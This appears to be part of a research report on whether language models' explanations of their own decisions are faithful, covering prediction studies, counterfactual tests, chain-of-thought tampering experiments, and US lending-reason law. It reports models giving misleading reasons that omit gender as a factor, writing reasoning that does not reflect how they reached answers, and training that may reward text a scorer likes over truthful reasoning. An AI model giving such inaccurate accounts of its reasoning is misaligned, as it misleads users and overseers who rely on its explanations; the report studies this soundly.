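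Higher accuracy did not always come with more useful explanations. The models averaged 58% accuracy on Pima Diabetes, compared with 71% on the marketing table and 65% on the income table, but their explanations were most useful on diabetes. On the employee table, Qwen 3 0.6B had the second-highest accuracy of the 18 models, at 50.1%, but its explanations had no detectable value to observers. Its accuracy is weak evidence of good judgment, since it gives nearly the same answer every time.

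These figures can't rule out a moderate link. The models come from only five families, and models in the same family are not independent. Accuracy also covers six datasets, while NSG covers seven. The researchers required each group of similar cases to include both outcomes, which probably lowered the accuracies and narrowed the differences between models. Two patients who differ in only one or two features but had different outcomes are hard for any model to tell apart.

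Accuracy does correlate clearly with the hit rate *without* explanations. The rank correlation is 0.73 for all 18 models and 0.54 without the three smallest. More accurate models are easier to predict, probably because they respond to the same well-known risk factors that the observers would use themselves. A bank's staff might therefore predict an accurate model's decisions well and attribute this to its explanations, even if they would have done just as well without reading them.

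### Stated confidence

A model's confidence might be a better guide than its accuracy to which explanations are informative. Mayne and colleagues grouped the results by the models' stated confidence on the first case. The NSG column is calculated here from their hit rates.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Hit rate without explanations | Hit rate with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 57.3% | 67.4% | 79.4% | 37% |
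| Medium | 58.1% | 68.6% | 78.8% | 32% |
| Low | 67.8% | 59.4% | 63.9% | 11% |

Explanations were most useful for predicting the model's next answer when the model was confident, but its confident answers were no more likely to be correct. Its low-confidence answers were the most accurate, though they made up only 2% of the data. The researchers conclude that a model's confidence predicts whether its explanation is faithful, but not whether its answer is right.

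The pattern held for all eight proprietary models between high and medium confidence. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations, for example, raised the hit rate by 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 points at medium confidence. Results for the smaller open models were mixed. Confidence may work as a signal because a model's answers are more stable when a case is far from the model's dividing line, and stable answers are easier to predict from a simple explanation. Comparing the gain for correct answers with the gain for incorrect ones would test this report's question more directly.

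### Explanations from other models

An explanation might help an observer even if it is not specific to the tested model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Difference |
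|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

The models' own explanations improved predictions more than another model's explanations did in every family, and the confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. But the other model's explanations still provided roughly 90% of the benefit. Information a model has only about itself accounts for at most 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG.

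The saleswoman's case shows how a model's own explanation can predict its next answer better than another model's explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also predicted that she would leave, but the main reason it gave was her low pay and junior position given her age and education. For the second employee, who had more education and had been at the company longer, Sonnet still predicted departure, while GPT-5.2 did not. Observers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation, but all five got both answers wrong when they had the other model's explanation instead.

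Such cases were uncommon, because capable models mostly agree about which factors matter. The explanations can still be faithful. If two models both rely on glucose to predict diabetes, either one's explanation correctly describes the other. But a high NSG can come largely from common knowledge, as in Kim and colleagues' study, where a language model explained classifiers quite well without consulting them.

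In an online summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that the remaining advantage might come from a model's ability to examine its own reasoning, or from facts it learned during training about its own behavior. Some models could also draw on their written reasoning when they explain an answer. The Gemma 3 models do not produce such reasoning, so it can't account for their 1.7-point advantage.

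### Which errors the explanations correct

Without explanations, the observers too often expected a small difference between two cases to change the model's answer, and correcting this mistake produced much of the gain. When the tested model gave the same answer to both cases, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them, depending on the observer. An explanation could reduce these errors just by making the first answer look well supported, even if it named the wrong features.

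Stronger observers also gained less from explanations. Without them, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash had hit rates of 78% and 79%, and explanations added about five percentage points. The three weaker observers started at 65% to 68% and gained 11 to 12 points. NSG was about 24% for the stronger pair and 33% to 36% for the others. The score therefore depends on the observer as well as on the model that wrote the explanation.

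For the same reason, NSG can miss faithful explanations. Suppose a model relies on late payments and its explanation cites them. If the loan officer already assumed that late payments mattered most, the explanation doesn't improve her predictions, and its NSG is zero. Unlike faithfulness, NSG depends on what the observer already knows.

### Noise and averages

No explanation can make a model perfectly predictable if the model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by asking them the same questions many times. An observer that always predicted the model's most common answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured values were 35.6% and 34.9%, less than half of those limits. Random variation therefore explains a minority of the shortfall, and a smaller share for Gemma than for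 Qwen.

The researchers also caution that NSG is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Suppose an observer predicts 80 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 86 with them. The explanations might have corrected 6 errors and caused none, or corrected 16 and caused 10. The NSG is 30% either way, but in the second case the explanations misled the observer about 10 people.

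The researchers looked for such failures by counting the explanations after which all five observers predicted the model's next answer wrongly. They call these explanations highly misleading. Across the ten models with tabulated results, their share ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The count may overstate the harm, since some observers would have been wrong without the explanation too.

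The more accurate models had somewhat fewer misleading explanations, with a rank correlation of −0.41 over the ten models by this reference's calculation. But this again depends on the smallest models, since the correlation is 0.13 without Qwen 3 0.6B and Gemma 3 1B.

GPT-5.2 gave one of the misleading explanations. In this dilemma, a car could stay on course and hit a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that a car should generally stay on course and not swerve into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same after giving a similar explanation. Neither model had cited gender as a reason.

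In the income data, however, such failures were no more common when the two cases differed in race, sex or age, but were more common when they differed in education or occupation. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.83 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as difficulty in describing complicated reasoning, not mainly as an attempt to hide bias. The result is an average over many cases and does not show that the models ignore race or sex, or that they always mention these features when they matter.

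### Human observers

All the observers in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people. Hong and Roth took yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, wrote several variations of each, and asked observers to predict how a model would answer the variations.

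Explanations improved the accuracy of both language models that served as observers, by about 30 percentage points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger one, averaged over three tested models. The 28 human volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers, improved only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

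People in this study became much more confident but hardly better at predicting the model's answers. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail in the explanation. The language-model observer agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, so a high NSG measured with language-model observers may not hold for loan officers or doctors. Hong and Roth also caution that an explanation can improve predictions without faithfully describing how the model decided.

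### Asking for the smallest change that would alter a decision

Harry Mayne also led a less encouraging study, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which models constructed counterfactuals for their own decisions. For example, a doctor might ask what would have to be different about a patient for the model to predict no heart disease, and the model might reply that a blood pressure of 110 would have changed its answer. Anyone can check this by giving the model the same case with that blood pressure in a new conversation.

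The researchers built three tables of 1,600 to 1,936 rows, each containing every combination of a few features. The income table had age and education, the house-price table had floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the heart disease table had age, sex, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers got a model's prediction for every row, which showed exactly where its answers changed. The rows are invented and have no recorded outcomes, so the study has no accuracy figures to compare with these results.

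A counterfactual is *valid* if the edited case really does change the model's answer. It is *minimal* if no smaller edit would have done so. To measure the size of an edit, the researchers divided the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaged over all the features:

distance = (1/p) × sum of (change in feature / range of feature),

where p is the number of features. In the heart disease table, blood pressure ranges from 110 to 180, a span of 70. Lowering it from 140 to 110 without changing the other three features gives a distance of (30/70) / 4 = 0.107. If lowering it to 130 would have been enough, the smallest possible distance was (10/70) / 4 = 0.036. The *excess distance* is the difference between the two, 0.071.

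Seven models each received two prompts for counterfactuals. One asked for an edit that would change the answer, and the other asked for the smallest such edit and explained how to measure distance. The table gives the results for heart disease. Excess distance is calculated only for valid counterfactuals.

| Model | Valid, any edit | Excess distance | Valid, smallest edit | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
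| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 0.19 | 31.6% | 0.010 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.30 | 25.3% | 0.011 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 93.7% | 0.41 | 33.7% | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 91.3% | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.47 | 23.1% | 0.071 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.34 | 19.2% | 0.005 |
| o3 | 100% | 0.50 | 31.8% | 0.021 |

When any edit was allowed, nearly all the counterfactuals worked, but the changes were so large that they revealed little about where the model's answer switches. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the table (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) 46% of the time.

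When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, the models usually changed too little. On average, only 27% of their counterfactuals were valid for heart disease, 20% for house prices and 36% for income. The valid ones were close to the smallest possible edit, mostly because the original case was already near the point where the prediction changes. No model found an exact minimal counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any table. A doctor who relied on one of these counterfactuals would usually be wrong about what would change the model's prediction.

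More capable models were not consistently better. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was best at producing valid small edits on income, o3 on house prices and DeepSeek-R1 32B on heart disease.

### Why the models miss their own dividing lines

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues considered several explanations for the failures. When they reworded the prediction prompt in 50 ways, 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals on the income table failed under every version, so unstable predictions were not the main cause, at least in that case. In a separate test, o3 always identified the closest of four cases, so trouble with the distance formula didn't fully explain the failures either. But the models that don't reason at length before answering were right only 58% to 72% of the time on that test.

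The researchers read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning. The model compared possible edits and calculated their distances correctly, but it did not try to predict how it would answer the edited case. It often treated the dividing line between answers as belonging to another system that it could not examine. A more detailed prompt got it to make such predictions, but they were often wrong, and the share of valid counterfactuals rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

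The researchers suggest that ordinary training does not reward a model for learning how it would behave in another conversation. Plunkett and colleagues show that models' self-reports can improve when training rewards accuracy, but those reports covered how much weight the models gave each factor, not where their answers would change.

### How both results can be true

Identifying which features matter and in which direction is easier than locating exactly where a decision changes. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from blood pressure alone, whenever the reading is 140 or above. Its explanation correctly cites high blood pressure, but if asked for the cutoff, it would give 150.

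An observer who accepts both statements will correctly predict the model's answers at seven of the eight blood pressure levels in the table, missing only 140, so the explanation is a good basis for prediction. But if a patient has a blood pressure of 160 and a doctor asks for the smallest reduction that would change the answer, the model proposes lowering it to 140, where it still predicts heart disease. The same one-step error makes the counterfactual invalid for every patient at 150 or above.

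The studies also set different standards for success. An explanation raises NSG if it makes the observer right somewhat more often, even if many of the observer's predictions are still wrong. A minimal counterfactual fails if it falls even slightly short of the model's decision boundary. The NSG study also sorted numerical features into broad bands, so observers rarely needed to know a precise cutoff. The two studies tested different generations of models, and newer ones might be better at finding their own decision boundaries.

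The results for large edits fit this account, since most models could name a change that moved their answer in the right direction. A borrower who asks such a model which factors counted against her may get a useful answer. If she asks exactly how much debt to pay off before reapplying, she should not rely on the answer until the bank has run the new figures through the model.

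## Accuracy and faithfulness in reasoning tasks outside scoring tables

The scoring studies compare few models, and many of those models barely do better than giving the same answer every time. Research on math, logic and law offers larger comparisons, on tasks that current models often get right. It examines a model's *chain of thought*, the steps the model writes before its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a juggler who has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. If the prompt ends with "Let's think step by step", the model writes that there are 8 golf balls and so 4 blue ones. Newer *reasoning models* write such steps without being prompted to.

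A model that has seen the puzzle before could produce the 4 directly, without using the steps it writes, even though they look like a record of how it got the answer.

### Altering the reasoning

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by keeping the question fixed, altering the steps and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose they change "8 golf balls" to "6 golf balls" and let the model continue. If the answer drops from 4 to 3, it depended on that step. If it stays at 4, the model either didn't use the step or corrected it without writing the correction down.

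*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several such tests. Some insert a mistake, delete steps or reword them. Others make the model answer before it has finished reasoning, or shuffle the options of a multiple-choice question. The logic is the same as in feature removal, but applied to reasoning steps instead of columns, and duplicate steps can hide reliance just as duplicate columns can. Shen and colleagues found these tests informative only when the answer depended on the altered step, which was more common in math than in factual questions.

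### Planting a flawed argument

The largest of these comparisons, *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, February 2026), covers 12 open reasoning models and 7,186 problems in seven tasks. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 write a believable but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each problem. They placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They then compared the result with the model's normal output.

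To count as faithful, a model must pass three checks:

- In the normal output, the reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion.
- The same holds after the planted argument, unless the model points out the flaw that made it change course.
- The planted argument changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its final answer.

Suppose the planted argument about the juggler takes half of all 16 balls to be blue and concludes that there are 8.

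| What the model does next | Final answer | Consistent | Something changed | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons toward 8, then answers 4 without explanation | 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Reasons toward 4 without mentioning the mistake | 4 | No | No | No |
| Points out the mistake and returns to 4 | 4 | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows a weakness in the measure. A model that openly corrects the mistake has been honest about its reasoning, but it fails because it returns to its original reasoning and answer. Han and colleagues include self-correction among their examples of faithful outputs, but under their formula it can pass only if the model's new reasoning or answer differs from the original. The rule therefore penalizes models that are good at catching errors, which are likely to be accurate.

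The researchers kept only cases in which the planted argument opposed the model's original reasoning, about 73% of the total. Overall, 50.3% of the outputs were faithful.

| Task | Average faithfulness | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 24.2% | 12.3% | 38.3% |
| Math | 28.1% | 7.0% | 47.9% |
| Questions on biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 13.7% | 81.7% |
| Checking claims against scientific tables | 57.9% | 22.6% | 89.8% |
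| Accepting or rejecting research papers | 58.0% | 46.7% | 98.5% |
| Logic | 58.3% | 8.6% | 88.6% |
| Law | 70.2% | 39.6% | 91.0% |

The range for research papers leaves out Qwen3-8B, which often wrote no reasoning on that task and scored 3.1%. The average includes its results and would rise to about 69% without them.

Han and colleagues suggest that math and code score low because a model has to repair an error to finish the problem, and often does so silently. A legal argument can lead to more than one conclusion, so a model can follow a flawed one to its end. The quality of the planted arguments may also matter, because a model can more easily ignore an argument that doesn't work. Human reviewers approved all 20 judgments on the legal arguments, but only 15 of 20 on math and 13 of 20 on code.

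Reading the normal outputs would have revealed little of this. Before the researchers planted anything, Qwen3-32B gave reasoning consistent with its answers 99% of the time but passed all three checks in only 73% of cases. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 93% and 56%.

### Faithfulness compared with accuracy

Each model has an accuracy score and a faithfulness score on each task, and Han and colleagues tested whether the two rise together. Plotting all the pairs of scores could mislead, because some tasks may be easier both to answer and to reason about consistently. Such differences between tasks, or general differences between models, would make accuracy and faithfulness look related even if neither affected the other.

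The researchers removed both kinds of difference before measuring the relationship. In the simplest version, this means calculating for each model and task

leftover = score − model's average − task's average + overall average.

Suppose a model's accuracy averages 70% over all tasks, all models average 75% on law, and the average over all models and tasks is 65%. The model's expected accuracy on law is then 70 + 75 − 65 = 80%. If it scores 84%, the leftover is 4 points. If the same calculation predicts 75% for faithfulness and the model scores 72%, the leftover is −3 points. This model is therefore more accurate but less faithful on law than expected.

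The weighted Pearson correlation between residual accuracy and residual faithfulness was 0.090, with a 95% interval from −0.141 to 0.312. The rank version was 0.145, with an interval from −0.086 to 0.362. Neither differs significantly from zero. Even at the top of the Pearson interval, accuracy would account for only about 10% of the remaining variation in faithfulness.

When a model did unusually well on a task, it was not noticeably more faithful there. A bank choosing between two models cannot use this result to tell whether the generally more accurate one is generally more faithful, because the calculation removes overall differences between models. Han and colleagues describe the trend before this adjustment only as shallow. With 12 models from a handful of families, a comparison of their overall averages would also be imprecise.

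The planted arguments also make a positive link between accuracy and faithfulness less likely to appear. Each supports a wrong answer, so a model that follows one consistently is faithful but wrong. The study is strong evidence that accuracy and faithful reasoning can occur without each other, but weaker evidence that they are unrelated in ordinary use, where nobody plants mistakes.

### Correct answers and faithful chains, case by case

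Shen and colleagues (October 2025) compared correctness and faithfulness for individual answers. They collected chains of thought from four models on questions about logic, math, common misconceptions and biomedicine. Two experts read each chain and judged whether it reflected how the model had reached its answer.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 (51.1%) | 185 (15.6%) | 76.6% |
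| Wrong answer | 189 (16.0%) | 204 (17.2%) | 48.1% |

Shen and colleagues report that nearly 40% of chains were incorrect, unfaithful or both, but their own counts give 48.9%. They call the correlation of 0.286 between correctness and faithfulness weak, though with 1,183 chains it is far too large to be due to chance. Of the faithful chains, 76.2% ended in a correct answer, compared with 47.6% of the unfaithful ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Learning that an answer is correct raises the probability that its chain is faithful from 67% to 77%.

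Part of this link probably comes from combining easy and hard questions. On the logic questions, the experts judged 18% of chains unfaithful for easy problems and 38% for hard ones. Hard problems also produce more wrong answers, so correctness and faithfulness would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

Differences between models have the same effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 206 chains that were both correct and faithful, and GPT-4o-mini produced 182. The two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, together produced 217, as well as 141 of the 204 chains that were wrong and unfaithful. Here the stronger models gave better answers and better-rated reasoning, which supports a link between accuracy and faithfulness across models, though four models are very few.

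Shen and colleagues point to an exception in math, where Qwen was more accurate than Llama (88.6% against 75.3%) but had more unfaithful reasoning chains (26% against 22%). With at most 100 questions per model, the difference in faithfulness is about four chains and could easily be due to chance.

They also report that models tend to reveal their mistakes in logic and math but to invent explanations when they lack factual knowledge. The counts offer little support for this. Among chains with wrong answers, the experts judged 84 of 165 faithful in logic and math (51%) and 105 of 228 in the other two subjects (46%).

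A more basic problem is that the experts could only read the chains. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that reading an explanation measures its plausibility. In one chain, the model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep and concluded, correctly, that it did not stand for anything. The experts marked the chain unfaithful for reversing its earlier reasoning without explanation, although the conclusion seems to follow from the Greek origin. They may have been right about how the model worked, but they could not have confirmed this from the text.

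The experts' labels also agreed poorly with tests that alter the reasoning. Shen and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For the test that inserts mistakes, agreement averaged only 0.20 over the 16 combinations of model and dataset. A language model prompted to judge the chains by similar criteria usually agreed with the experts better, as expected, since it also read the text. The link between correct answers and "faithful" chains may therefore largely reflect how coherent the writing is.

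### Larger models and different training

Studies disagree about whether more capable models are more faithful. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* found that faithfulness increased with size, while in Mayne and colleagues' study the value of explanations leveled off early. Han and colleagues' results are mixed. The table shows the four pairs of models from the same family that differ mainly in size.

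| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B and 32B) | 42.0% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen versions (7B and 32B) | 61.4% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama versions (8B and 70B) | 58.5% | 56.5% |
| gpt-oss (20B and 120B) | 32.1% | 27.5% |

These studies measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict one another. A large model might be better at mentioning the facts that affected its answer and also better at noticing a planted error, which can lower its score under Han and colleagues' rule. The test is doubtful for commercial models because the researchers could not insert text directly into the hidden reasoning, so they presented the flawed argument as an earlier turn in the conversation. On math, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 13.3%, largely because GPT-5.1 often treated the argument as the user's and criticized it.

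Training seems to matter more consistently than size. Han and colleagues tested two models, MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B, at different stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate complete worked solutions, they scored 60.1% and 61.4%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and proper format, then reduced the scores to 46.3% and 50.9%.

A reward for correct answers does not depend on whether the model's reasoning is consistent with them. The researchers also applied a publicly available reward for step-by-step reasoning to outputs from four DeepSeek-R1 models. Inconsistent outputs scored slightly higher on average than consistent ones, 0.67 against 0.63. This suggests one way a model could become more accurate while becoming less faithful, though two model families are too few to establish how often this happens.

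### Training a model to cite table cells

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (May 2026) reported in *RSAT* that faithfulness improved greatly and answers also got better. They trained six small Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about tables and cite the cells behind each step. For example, a step might state that a team had 15 wins and give the row and column where that number appears.

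The models first imitated about 900 worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then went through reinforcement learning with a reward that combined several scores:

reward = answer score + 0.3 × valid citations + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × brevity − format penalty.

The answer score is F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one. The support score, which Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy call faithfulness, is another language model's estimate of how likely the cited cells are to imply the written step. The second stage of training raised average faithfulness from 0.224 to 0.826 and answer F1 by about 0.09.

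In a follow-up experiment, they repeated the training for the two largest models without the reward for support. The results cast doubt on their interpretation that grounding the steps in the table led to the better answers.

| Model | Support, full reward | Support, no reward for it | Answer F1, full reward | Answer F1, no reward for support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.977 | 0.117 | 0.619 | 0.635 |
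| Llama 8B | 0.972 | 0.031 | 0.647 | 0.638 |

Support collapsed, but the answers were about as good as before. The improvement in F1 therefore probably came from the reward for correct answers. After the full training, however, models with better answers tended to have higher support. The rank correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.73, but with six models it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant.

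The support score doesn't measure whether a model relied on the evidence it cites either. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant because of her postcode, but writes that her income is $2,400 and cites the income cell. The step scores well because the cell fully supports the sentence, although income had nothing to do with the decision. The scoring model provided both the training reward and the final evaluation, so the trained models may partly have learned to write sentences it rates highly. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge this and call for a check by human readers.

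A loan officer can still use the cells cited in an explanation to check quickly whether the model has misread an applicant's file, but she can't tell from them whether the cited facts decided the case.

### From worked problems to risk scores

Most of these tasks have answers that someone can check, whereas loan outcomes depend partly on chance, which weakens any link between correct answers and faithful reasoning. Suppose Shen and colleagues' figures held for loans, but chance reversed 30% of the outcomes. About 60% of faithful chains and 49% of unfaithful ones would then match the recorded outcome, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 1.6 to 1.2. A correct prediction would raise the probability that a chain is faithful from 67% to only about 72%.

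The task most like credit scoring is deciding whether to accept a research paper. Both require a yes-or-no decision on a long file, and reasonable people may disagree about the answer. Models were fairly faithful when judging papers, but partly because they could follow a flawed argument without running into an obvious contradiction. In lending, a model could likewise reason consistently from a mistake in an applicant's file to the wrong decision.

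The effect of training on correct answers is more likely to carry over. A lender that fine-tunes a model to predict repayment rewards it only for the prediction, so the training does not encourage truthful reasons. If the model writes its reasoning before it gives a score, the lender can adapt Han and colleagues' test. For example, the lender could insert a false statement that an applicant has never paid late, then check whether the score changes and whether the model flags the error.

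A model that returns only a score, as in Li and colleagues' tests, gives no reasoning to alter. If a loan officer asks for a reason afterward, the model writes it after producing the score, so changing that text can't change the score. She would have to edit the applicant's data instead, as researchers did in the scoring studies.

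## Whether accurate decisions still owe the true reasons

If a system's decisions are reliable enough, perhaps nobody needs to know what drove them. A patient whose cancer a model correctly detects may not care which part of the scan it used. Most of the debate over whether accuracy is enough concerns models that read medical images and conventional risk scores, but its arguments also apply to language models.

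### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that evidence of benefit to patients could justify a diagnostic system that nobody can explain, just as similar evidence has justified drugs whose workings were unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

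He also argues that medical explanations are often wrong and that doctors who trusted them have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. Doctors' judgments can be opaque too, since the reasons they give afterward may not be the ones that led to the decision.

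Insisting on explanations leads to more wrong decisions if the explainable system is less accurate. Suppose 100 of a clinic's patients have cancer, and an opaque system detects 90 of them while an explainable one detects 80. Choosing the explainable system would leave ten more patients undiagnosed.

London sets a high standard for reliability. He would restrict each system to tasks on which researchers have tested it with data from varied settings, and would compare it with current care in trials on new patients. The language models in the scoring studies have not met this standard, because they scored only past records and their accuracy was modest.

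London's comparison with medicine also doesn't fit false explanations well. A doctor who prescribes a drug with an unknown mechanism knows that she doesn't understand it, but a leaflet describing the wrong mechanism could lead her to give it to the wrong patients. Radical mastectomy is an example of a treatment that harmed patients because of a plausible but false explanation. London's argument therefore supports using a well-tested model with no explanation more than using one with a false explanation.

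### Replacing black boxes with simpler models

Rudin objects to explaining black boxes at all, which are models that are too complicated to understand or that their owners keep secret. She mainly criticizes building a second, simpler model to explain the first. If the simpler model matched the original perfectly, one could use it instead. If it matches 90% of the time, Rudin points out, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user can't be certain which explanations to trust. Users face the same uncertainty when a language model explains its own decisions, even though there is no second model.

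She would instead use models that people can read directly. One such model predicts that a defendant will be arrested within two years if any of three rules applies:

- He is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses.
- The defendant has more than three prior offenses.

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, much as Dressel and Farid found for their two-feature formula.

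Readable models can also help researchers improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team compared on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team correct problems in the data and discard false assumptions, which led to larger improvements.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand what a system does, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions. Those benefits have to be demonstrated. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations made people much more confident about predicting a model's answers but hardly any better at it. A doctor who justifies a treatment with an unfaithful explanation may also misinform the patient about why the system recommended it.

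Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables with meaningful columns. It is weaker for scans and doctors' notes, and she acknowledges that readable models can take considerable expertise and computing power to build. But for tables like the ones in this report, the case for accepting an unexplained language model is weak. LightGBM predicted repayment better than the language models in AlMarri and colleagues' comparison. It is not readable in Rudin's sense, but it shows that a lender doesn't need a language model to get accurate predictions from a table.

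### A correct denial with a false reason

Suppose a bank's model denies a loan to anyone with two or more late payments in the past two years. An applicant has $9,000 of debt and paid bills late 3, 8 and 14 months ago. The model denies her application, and she would have defaulted, so the denial is correct. But the model's explanation, which the bank copies into its letter to her, is that she has too much debt.

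She can spare $500 a month and plans to reapply in 17 months. The table compares what happens if she believes the letter with what happens if the bank tells her the true reason. It ignores interest.

| | Letter cites debt | Letter cites late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the $500 a month | Repays debt | Builds a reserve for bills |
| Debt after 17 months | $500 | $9,000 |
| New late payments | 1, when money runs short | 0 |
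| Late payments in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Decision | Denied | Approved |

Repaying the debt did her some good, but it did not help her application, and it left her without the cash to pay one bill on time. More accurate predictions would not have helped her, because the bank's original decision was already correct.

The accuracy defense has another weakness in lending. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but usually not whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it usually can't tell from its records how many of its denials were mistakes.

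A true reason also tells a loan applicant what the model relies on, which she needs to know if she wants to change the bank's decision. It may not help a patient in the same way, because a test result can help a model predict a disease without causing it. Changing that result might do nothing for the patient's health.

### The US duty to give lending reasons

In the US, a lender that denies an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or notify her of her right to ask for them, even if the decision was accurate. This requirement comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it.

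The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that a lender's reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the denial. It must disclose the factor even if the applicant might not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the age of a car.

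In this report's terms, the law requires reasons to be faithful even when they are not plausible. Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons for denial, but a lender may not check the closest one if it used a different factor. CustomsMobile, a website that hosts the regulation, gives the example of a lender that considers only bank references. Such a lender must cite "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would be inaccurate.

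The duty to give reasons doesn't require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so listing "length of residence" is enough. Nor does the lender have to give a fixed number of reasons, although the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. The letter can therefore be accurate without telling the applicant how much she would have to change.

The commentary also allows more than one way to choose the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the passing mark, or among all applicants. It then cites the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. The invented scores below show that the choice of average can change the reasons cited.

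| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the passing mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 38 | 18 |
| Income | 30 | 38 | 8 | 52 | 22 |

For one applicant, payment history ranks first when the lender compares her with people near the passing mark, and income ranks first when it compares her with everyone. Both rankings describe the same scoring system. Shapley values also depend on the comparison group.

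These methods need a number of points for each factor, which a language model doesn't usually produce. A lender could instead rerun the application, changing one feature at a time to a value typical of approved applicants. The CFPB accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar. Copying the model's explanation into the letter would be risky, because in AlMarri and colleagues' tests the stated direction of a feature's effect often disagreed with the measured direction.

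### Which US guidance still stands

In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular on credit decisions made with complex algorithms. It covered lenders that used artificial intelligence in any part of a credit decision, according to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. The CFPB rejected the excuse that a model was too complicated to explain, and warned that lenders using approximate explanations had to be able to check that those explanations were accurate. It also issued a circular on the misuse of sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025.

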